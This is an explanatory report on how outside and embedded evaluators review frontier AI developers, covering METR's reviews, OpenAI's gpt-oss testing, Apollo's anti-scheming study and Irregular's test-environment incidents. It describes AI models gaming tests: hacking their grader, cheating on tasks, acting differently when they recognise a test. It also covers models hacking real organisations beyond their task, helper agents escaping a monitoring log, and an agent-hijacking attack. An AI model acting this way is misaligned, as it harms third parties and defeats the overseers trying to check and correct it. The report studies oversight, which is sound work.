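# Evaluation teams attached to AI developers: advising, building tools or making operational decisions

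## What are evaluators attached to AI developers, and what can they be asked to do?

Evaluators attached to AI developers are specialists who examine how dangerous a company's AI models are and how well the company controls them. These developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models, called frontier models. Some evaluators work for the developer. Others work for nonprofits, consultancies or government institutes, and since the autumn of 2026 a few of these outsiders have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

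An evaluation is a structured test or review of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its developer has safeguarded it. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations examine the company's safety procedures instead of testing the model.

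An internal evaluation team works for the developer itself. Anthropic's is called the Frontier Red Team ("red-teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The team stress-tests each new version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and most large AI companies have something similar, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes one such test, which a reporter watched in late 2024. Newton Cheng, who ran the team's cybersecurity work, launched a thousand copies of a model at once, each instructed to hack a simulated target and steal data. Part of Logan Graham's job as head of the team was to work out when a model was too dangerous to release, so an internal evaluator can be closely involved in a release decision.

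An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that assesses a developer's models or practices. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and the same handful of names keeps coming up. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests models before release and reviews risk reports, in which developers present arguments and evidence about the risks of their models and practices. Apollo Research, in Britain, looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Redwood Research focuses on the danger that humans lose control of AI systems, and SecureBio focuses on what models can do in biology. Transluce, a nonprofit, studies AI models more generally, and its head of governance chairs the evaluators' industry group. The US and UK governments also run their own institutes,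 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with both.

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside an AI developer, with access to the developer's internal systems and people, but remain employed by the outside organisation. They may see material that is never made public, such as checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at particular points in its training.

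### From a finding to a response

These definitions leave open what an evaluator should do when she finds a problem. Suppose a fictional developer, Northfield, runs several thousand AI agents on its own research. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, writing code and issuing commands to computers. Northfield's monitoring system copies the agents' commands to a log, a second model reads the log, and a staff member gets an alert when something looks suspicious. An engineer tells an evaluator that agents have recently begun starting helper agents on other machines, and the evaluator wonders whether the helpers' commands reach the log. She has agents issue a harmless, recognisable command in 100 runs and finds it in the log for 88 of them. In the other 12, a helper had issued the command.

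So far she has only made an assessment. She knows that the monitoring misses one kind of activity and why, but not how often helpers appear in ordinary work or whether any of them has done harm unobserved. These limits will apply to whatever she does next, and they are hard to remove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to be sure results hold outside the particular settings of a test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them.

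In an advisory role, the evaluator gives Northfield findings and recommendations that it is free to reject. She writes up the 100 runs, says how serious she thinks the gap is, and recommends that the company extend the log to helper agents and forbid helpers in the meantime. Northfield's managers may agree, or they may decide that three weeks of engineering time is too much for a gap that has not yet caused harm. If they wait and a helper then does damage, they are responsible for it, while she is responsible for the accuracy of her finding and for having stated it clearly enough that nobody could miss the point. She can also repeat the test a month later and report the result with no repair of her own to defend. The weakness of this role is that Northfield may not act on her advice, and she may find the same 12 commands missing.

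CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user, followed this pattern in July 2025. CAISI staff found two vulnerabilities and combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI, CAISI reported the problem and OpenAI fixed it.

The evaluator could instead fix the gap herself. In a tool-building role, she makes tests, monitors, training methods or test environments that the developer then uses. Here she would write the missing software that sends the helpers' commands to the log. Nobody understands the gap better, so it might be ready in days. But responsibility becomes harder to assign. If her software drops commands when the system is busy, responsibility could fall on her for writing it or on Northfield's engineers for accepting it and choosing to rely on it. And if she repeats the 100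 runs herself, she is doing self-review, which means assessing work that one did or helped to do. Somebody else has to run the test for the result to be as credible.

In a milder version, the evaluator builds no monitor and only gives Northfield her test to run every week. This gives Northfield a routine check and is probably worth doing. But engineers who know exactly which command she looks for can, without any bad intent, end up with a log that records that command and little else, and she loses some of her ability to surprise them.

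The third possibility is to give her a part in operational decisions, which directly change what the developer does, such as starting, pausing or releasing a model. Northfield might let her shut down helper agents until all 100 commands reach the log, give her a vote on the committee that decides, or require her signature before the agents can restart. Her finding can then no longer go unread. But she becomes responsible for three weeks of lost research if the gap was trivial, and for the damage if she let the agents carry on. She also needs to know things she could not learn from her test, such as what a shutdown would disrupt and whether the researchers will move their work to a less closely watched system. Once she has approved a restart, any later evidence that helpers were causing harm is also evidence against her judgement, so someone who took no part in the decision has to weigh it.

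Actual jobs mix these roles. An internal evaluator may recommend a fix, write it and sit in the release meeting, all in the same week. Outside organisations mix them too. OpenAI brought in the firm Goodfire in November 2026 to analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the work was mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire was also to publish its findings. The work therefore combined assessment with a good deal of tool-building. Advice can also become a decision in effect. If Northfield promises in advance to stop its agents whenever more than five commands go missing, the evaluator who counts them determines whether the work stops, even though she has no formal authority.

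### From the 2023 pilots to the 2026 pledges

The first well-known outside evaluations of frontier models took place in the first half of 2023, when a team called ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became the separate organisation METR that December, according to METR's *Updates*. The team wanted to know whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Its head, Beth Barnes, described the procedure in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. Her colleagues wrote a small program that turned the model into an agent, gave it tools for using a computer and the internet, fine-tuned it (trained it further) to use those tools well, and then tried to get it to complete the subtasks that self-copying would require.

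The team could not carry out that whole procedure with GPT-4. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of the model but did not let it fine-tune them, and the team never had the released version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged these limits when it published the results, and said that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the released version.

Many people nonetheless thought that an independent body had audited the two models. METR later wrote that it had not audited anything, and that the work had been either an informal pilot of what an audit might involve or a research collaboration. Its staff had worked under nondisclosure agreements, so they were neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Nobody had formally expected the findings to inform a decision about release. METR also said that its access had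 been too limited for a proper evaluation. In terms of the Northfield example, this was an assessment with a weak advisory role.

The pilots did not quickly become routine. A critic who followed the companies' safety practices complained in 2024 that they hardly used outside evaluators. METR seemed to have had no special access since the pilots, and the critic knew of only one recent case in which a company had shared an unreleased model with an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, which was Google DeepMind's minimal sharing with the UK institute. One reader replied that, according to someone at a leading company, the reason was that outside evaluators were slow and the company's own staff were far better at drawing out what a model could do. The remark is second-hand but plausible, and embedding evaluators is supposed to remove the handicap it describes.

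Matters improved somewhat from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums giving the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to new models before and after release. The institute was to give the companies feedback, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. By October 2025 METR was publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. That exercise is a precedent for letting an outsider attack internal safeguards, though it was short and had a single purpose.

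This became a public cause in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The blogger Zvi recounted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the agents were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and they also tried to hack the program grading them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, the attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors. The first of his three proposals was that every frontier company should give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded outside evaluators, such as METR. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment,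 meaning whether models do what their developers intend. The alignment assessment would cover the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require it of the other companies.

Amodei used "employee-like" to mean that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, with "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. He also said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. He wanted outsiders because, although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include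 and omit", a line highlighted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day. He agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and said that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access to its systems. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that this matched Amodei's first step but did not endorse his whole plan. Within days OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

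Neither pledge gave evaluators a say in whether a model gets trained or released. Evaluators in a purely advisory role could do all three of Amodei's tasks (verifying, reporting and helping to assess), and the company could still overrule them every time. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes sit alongside a bank's employees, but bank supervisors answer to a government, while the evaluators in his plan would be invited by the company. The voluntary White House Accord that six companies signed later that month did not change this, nor did the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI later made with particular evaluators.

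The pledges also emphasize two terms that would soon cause argument. Redaction is the removal of information from a report before publication at the developer's request. Disclosure of limits, which Apollo Research calls meta-transparency, is the evaluator's right to say publicly what it could not see, test or print. An evaluator with this right can accept a fair amount of redaction, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

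### Knowledge, influence and independence

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that they can learn things they could not learn from outside. Nobody could find the Northfield gap by experimenting only with the finished model. Finding it took access to the raw log, permission to make agents do odd things, and a chance remark from an engineer. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same point about real companies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that employees tell evaluators what they are overlooking. Outside evaluations can be very limited by comparison. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, whereas the evaluators' own standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

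Closeness may also increase evaluators' influence, meaning how much their findings change what the developer does. A manager is more likely to act on a warning from someone who knows the system and can explain the warning in person.

Attaching evaluators to a developer may reduce their independence, meaning their freedom to choose questions, reach conclusions and report them without pressure from the party under assessment. Some of that pressure exists even before they are attached. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, doubted that this can be avoided, since people with the necessary expertise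 will usually have met. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the problem arises because the companies hold all the bargaining power.

Working inside the developer's offices could make this worse. The engineer who told Northfield's evaluator about the helper agents may also be responsible for the monitoring system she criticizes in her report, and she will want him to keep talking to her. The managers who read the report also decide whether she keeps her access to the building.

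## What does advice from evaluators change?

An advisory review starts when a developer sends an evaluator a draft, such as a plan for testing a model or a report on the risks of a model that the public already uses. The evaluator asks about whatever is missing or unclear and sends back recommendations. The developer decides which to accept and, if the process works well, explains why it declined the rest. Then one or both of them publish an account of the review, usually after the developer has checked the evaluator's text for confidential information.

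METR has advised OpenAI and, repeatedly, Anthropic, and has published enough detail to show the results. Its advice improved tests and written arguments, sometimes substantially. Examples of its advice changing a decision about a model are much harder to find.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI cannot recall such a model or add safeguards later, so it wanted to know beforehand what a malicious user could turn it into. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers simulated this misuse. They trained the model to comply with dangerous requests, then trained one copy on web browsing and expert biology data and another on hacking challenges. They wanted to see whether either copy would reach "High" capability, a danger threshold in the company's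 safety rules.

OpenAI had already tried the method on another of its models, o4-mini, and it asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to criticise it. The reviewers received a draft paper, details of the training data, and an hour to question its authors. According to METR's October 2025 account, OpenAI's guidelines limited recommendations to additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities. Recommendations also had to bear on catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions about safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

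METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. The most important were probably those about ProtocolQA, a test in which a model reads a laboratory procedure containing a mistake and has to say how to fix it. OpenAI's o3 model, which was close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA. A flaw in that test could therefore change how OpenAI classified a model. METR asked OpenAI to check the test's robustness and to train the attacker's copy on similar material.

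OpenAI did both. It re-ran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because the earlier version had overestimated their performance, and it added training data in which o3 had planted errors in biology procedures. It also added a test built from procedures that experts had written up themselves, so that a model could not have found the answers online. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored below the experts on both tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that had received METR's recommendations, concluded that the model did not reach High.

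OpenAI published its reasons for declining three urgent recommendations. It did not say who made them, but none of them matches any of METR's six recommendations.

- A reviewer wanted every test to use best-of-N sampling, which means running the model several times and keeping its best answer. OpenAI had done some of this elsewhere and expected little from doing the rest.
- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, since it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI thought that this would leave a major gap, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
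- A reviewer wanted an estimate of how far an open model could fill in for closed models when they refuse to answer. OpenAI replied that its closed models almost never refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used for testing, so the comparison would reveal little.

OpenAI told METR why it rejected some of METR's less urgent recommendations, but the public has only METR's tally of how many were adopted. By that tally, OpenAI carried out five of seven recommendations on drawing out capabilities, two of six on additional tests, and one of three requests for information. It did not adopt METR's one suggestion about safeguards.

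After publication, METR could check whether the paper included the promised changes to the experiment, but not how OpenAI decided from the results whether to call a model High. METR had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for setting them. METR had also compared the published paper with the earlier draft on this point, but OpenAI had METR remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential.

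### Anthropic's risk reports

For Anthropic, METR reviewed a whole argument about risk instead of a single method. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR whether the evidence and reasoning supported that conclusion for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable.

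METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that its staff saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from the company's alignment tests. They also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. To catch any misrepresentation, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer models.

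One item on the checklist concerned the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intent, but if training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave its intentions out. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the clearest case in METR's reviews of a developer correcting a belief about its own model because of a reviewer's question.

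METR agreed that the risk was very low. It disagreed with some of the steps, mainly because it thought a model could pursue misaligned aims, or recognise that it was in a test, without writing this down. Over successive drafts, the number of issues METR raised fell from 23 to 12, although some of the 12 were new.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) addressed the same question for Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had the unredacted report and an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also drew on its own tests of the model. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, and nobody can have that kind of evidence before a release.

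METR had two major disagreements with Anthropic this time. The first was about Anthropic's alignment tests, which METR thought might miss things because the model could tell they were tests. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tasks, against five for the previous model, though it had not tested the two models in the same way. The second was about Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not do very much on its own, a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but five had originally said this was likely or already possible and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

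Anthropic revised its report within three weeks of first sharing it, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. Most of the eight concerned unexplained reasoning, loose wording or scope, which a careful rewrite can fix. METR kept both of its major disagreements. It published reviews of both versions and told readers to rely on the first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. That seems right, since a review of only the revised version would have hidden how much needed fixing.

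In May, METR (2026) was harsher about another Anthropic argument, that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Here too the evidence included a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but still objected that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

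By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based this estimate on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has probably not overlooked severe misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument on METR's behalf that October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Zvi wrote in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

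Anthropic redacted nothing from this review. METR made small changes after hearing from the company and kept its conclusions. The review appeared two months after the report, so any effect on Anthropic's argument will probably appear only in the next report. There are hints of slower influence, though. In the August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. METR had been raising this objection since the pilot, but Anthropic may well have reached the same view without METR.

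### Counting accepted recommendations

One way to measure an adviser's influence is the adoption rate, the share of recommendations that the developer accepts. The gpt-oss review is the best case for testing this measure because both the adviser and the developer published counts.

| What is counted | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's recommendations, as METR read OpenAI's model card | 9 of 17 | 53% |
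| METR's recommendations, by METR's own tally | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| METR's urgent recommendations, by METR's own tally | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| All reviewers' recommendations, according to OpenAI | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| All reviewers' urgent recommendations, according to OpenAI | 9 of 12 | 75% |

The same exercise therefore gives figures from 47% to 83%. The difference between nine and eight probably comes from the request for clear thresholds, which METR classed as partly addressed. The counts of urgent items are also inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six of those as urgent, the other reviewers made only five, so at most 11 can be urgent, not 12.

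A recommendation can also be counted as adopted when the evaluator has confirmed only part of it. METR had asked for plots showing how the model's performance in biology and hacking improves as it gets more computation per question. OpenAI wrote that it had added plots for both. METR found plots for only one evaluation but still counted the recommendation as implemented.

A bigger problem is that some recommendations matter much more than others. OpenAI's refusal to drop ProtocolQA may have mattered more than several of the recommendations it accepted. ProtocolQA was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's models still fell short of experts, so without it the models might have come closer to a High rating. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published how it combines the tests. The refusal may also have been correct, in which case a higher adoption rate would have meant a worse assessment.

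The adoption rate also depends on what evaluators propose. OpenAI's 14-day limit ruled out slow or expensive suggestions in advance, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may withhold others herself. Suppose Northfield's evaluator makes ten recommendations. Nine concern the wording of the monitoring policy, and the tenth is to stop using helper agents for three weeks. If Northfield accepts only the first nine, her adoption rate is 90%, but the helpers' commands still do not reach the log. If she foresees the refusal and leaves out the tenth, her rate is 100%. Judging evaluators by their adoption rates would therefore reward them for withholding advice they expect to be refused. There is no sign that METR did this, and its repeated requests for OpenAI's thresholds suggest the opposite.

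Such a count misses some of evaluators' influence, because they can affect a developer's work without recommending anything. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

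A better record would include, for each recommendation, what the developer would have to spend or give up to follow it, whether the developer already planned to do it, and which decision it might change. Compiling this takes judgement and doesn't produce a percentage, but it would at least distinguish a recommendation to redraw a graph from one to delay a release.

### Should evaluators stop at advice?

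The main argument for evaluators only advising is that responsibility stays with the developer, as it did at Northfield. OpenAI's own committee decided that gpt-oss-120b was below the High threshold, so METR has to defend only the quality of its review. METR could call Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate because METR had neither run the survey nor approved anything based on it. An adviser can also leave the developer to weigh the evidence against costs the adviser may not understand.

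Even giving advice involves a little self-review, because if the developer follows it, the evaluators then review a text they helped shape. Publishing their review of the original draft, as METR did in 2026, largely solves this problem.

The objection is that a developer can ignore advice whenever following it would be burdensome. Most of the advice that OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have accepted took days or weeks of work to follow, such as re-running a test, adding training data or clarifying a paragraph. Sharing the High thresholds would instead have limited OpenAI's freedom to interpret a result after seeing it, and METR never received them. Anthropic's record is more ambiguous. In the 2025 pilot review, METR recommended tests of whether models can tell an evaluation from real use, and better ways of establishing what models cannot do. Five months later, METR's two major disagreements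 over Opus 4.6 were about these same points. Anthropic may not have been unwilling, since such tests are hard to build, but METR still thought they were feasible. METR also advised Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. METR's appendix tallies the issues that Anthropic's revision resolved, but does not record what happened to this recommendation.

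These cases don't show how developers treat very unwelcome advice, because METR never gave any. In every review of Anthropic, it agreed that the risk was low or very low. That includes METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), although METR thought it plausible that models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 were also already in public use when METR finished reviewing them. The gpt-oss review came before the release, but OpenAI had excluded the question of whether to release the models. Apollo Research has warned that evaluators' findings need to influence actual decisions, and so far there is little evidence that METR's have.

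One remedy would be to give evaluators binding powers. A milder one would leave the decision with the developer but require it to answer every urgent recommendation in writing before it releases a model, early enough for the evaluator to reply. OpenAI came close to this by publishing reasons for its three refusals, but it published them on the day of the release.

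## Should evaluators build the developer's tools?

The main weakness of advice is that the developer may not act on it, and building a tool avoids that problem. The necessary skills are also scarce. Irregular, an Israeli company that builds simulated computer networks to test whether AI models can hack, has supplied Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and it has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that outside partners offer more diverse test environments than it could build alone. Ordinary monitoring products do badly on hacking tests because they raise alarms about attacks the model is supposed to carry out, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Someone who understands the tests, quite likely an evaluator, has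 to build a better monitor.

An evaluator who builds a tool for the developer and then tests it is reviewing her own work. She already believes that the tool works, and she will tend to look for faults in the places she thought about while building it, so even if she is honest, she can miss faults that an outsider would notice. Finding a fault may also embarrass her or lose her customers.

### What the builder can still judge

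How much impartiality an evaluator gives up depends on what she builds. She gives up very little by building shared test software. For example, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, in 2024. Inspect gives tasks to a model, lets the model use tools, records what happens and scores the result. Nothing in it depends on whether a particular company's model is safe, so the institute can use it to evaluate OpenAI's models as impartially as before. The institute is a poor judge only of Inspect itself, for instance of whether a scoring error has made every model look weaker than it is.

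A test environment is the setting in which a model attempts a task, such as an imitation company network with a secret hidden in it. The builder can usually report fairly on whether a model found the secret, because she has no stake in the answer, but she is less well placed to judge whether the network was realistic or properly sealed off from the outside world. If the developer later trains its model in the same environment, a good score in it no longer means much, no matter who reports it.

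An evaluator who builds a monitoring product can still test what a model is able to do. But she shouldn't assure the public that the developer would notice misbehaviour, because she would be vouching for her own product. If she sells it to several companies, she could also be biased against monitoring that a developer built itself, since every gap she finds in it is a reason to buy hers.

Building training methods compromises an evaluator's impartiality more than building other tools, because training methods change the model itself. An evaluator who helped train a model not to deceive people will want it to be honest, and she will be partly judging her own work in almost any later assessment of its honesty.

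### Irregular's test environments

Irregular's environments contained capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. During some of these exercises in 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems instead.

Anthropic found the problem first, when it searched its own records after the Hugging Face attack. It had told Claude that the exercises were simulations without internet access, but the machines were connected because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew. Three Claude models had reached three organisations. One got into a database with several hundred rows of real company data, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic thought either company could have caught the error by checking the connections or reading the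 logs more carefully, and said it would approach the repairs as if it were responsible. The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, dated from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It also happened in an environment obtained from Irregular.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had notified it six days earlier. It gave a similar account, in which a misconfigured environment had let its models onto the internet and one of them attacked a real website that happened to share a name with the fictional target. OpenAI said this was separate from the Hugging Face attack, although The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) later attributed the Hugging Face attack to Irregular's tests as well. Meta blamed its supplier more directly, with its spokesman citing "a misconfiguration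 by Irregular" (quoted in Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*).

Google said nothing publicly until September, when it confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. It told the Guardian, The Irish Times' source, that it had seen no need to disclose this publicly because the model had done no damage, and that Gemini had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google informed the three companies and did not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

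Irregular accepted that its setup was at fault. Its engineers had invented a company name without realising that it matched an obscure real domain, and internet access was on when it should have been off. Irregular said that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, which made them hard to spot. It typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. Irregular disabled the evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

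All these accounts point to the same cause, but some details don't match. Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic's first three incidents took place in three different scenarios. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had informed all four developers, but Anthropic says that it notified Irregular. Irregular was also slow to tell the public how far the problem extended. In early August it declined to say whether it had other affected clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026), and Google's incidents came out six weeks later. Irregular said it had waited out of respect for its customers' own disclosure processes. Suppliers normally defer to their customers in this way, but doing so is awkward for an evaluator that the public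 relies on.

Irregular had been both. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that "independent third party labs" helped it validate key risks. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, which was Irregular's name at the time.

After the incidents, Irregular investigated its own work, and OpenAI based part of its account on that investigation. Irregular concluded that the episode revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model, since most frontier models could have exploited a site that was so poorly protected. Anthropic, however, found a difference between its models in the transcripts. Its oldest model carried on after recognising that the target was real, while its newest one stopped, though Anthropic warned against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases.

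The misconfiguration explanation is very probably true. It also suits the developers, who can treat the incidents mainly as an operational failure, and Irregular, which can say that it has fixed the fault. Someone who neither built the environment nor trained the models should judge how much the models' behaviour contributed. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, because it opened talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

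### Apollo's training study and its monitoring product

Apollo Research's 2025 work with OpenAI is good evidence in favour of evaluators building the developer's tools. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni et al., 2025) describes their attempt to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Since nobody can observe scheming directly, the researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test.

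They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason before acting about a written set of principles against covert action and deception. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments in total, that differed substantially from the training material. The share of cases in which the model acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers also tried the method on a model they had given a hidden goal. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing the goal, but further red-teaming still brought out misbehaviour.

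The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed by experiment that a model acts covertly less often when it believes this. This is a serious complication, because some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. To their credit, the researchers investigated this possibility and said they could not rule it out. But the people who had helped develop the treatment also decided how to measure its success, and a separate team might have chosen harder tests.

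Apollo kept assessing OpenAI's models after the study. *A Science of Scheming*, from Apollo, lists assessments of six OpenAI releases before the study appeared and six more by July 2026. Most of the later ones found no great increase in risk over earlier models. In February 2026, however, Apollo reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had achieved near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, a result OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed. In July it published a paper on whether visible misbehaviour is declining because models are becoming aligned or because they are getting better at doing what they think a grader rewards. The same doubt applies to Apollo's own result from 2025. None of this suggests that Apollo was protecting its earlier work, though outsiders can't know what it chose not to investigate.

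Apollo also sells a product for monitoring AI agents, and in November 2026 it agreed to put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine four claims (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), two of which relate to Apollo's other work. One is that OpenAI's training gave its models no incentive to subvert their developers. If OpenAI has used anything derived from the 2025 method, Apollo will be assessing the effects of training it helped design. The other is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. In assessing that claim, Apollo might judge a monitor it had supplied too leniently, or a competing one too harshly.

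These conflicts are manageable, but readers need to know about them. Apollo's two planned reports could state which OpenAI models, if any, received training based on the joint study and whether OpenAI uses Apollo's monitor. If any model received that training, or if OpenAI uses the monitor, another evaluator should examine the corresponding claim.

### Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its staff at OpenAI use Goodfire's software to find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Although this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, OpenAI announced it as an independent assessment, alongside those by METR, Apollo and Transluce.

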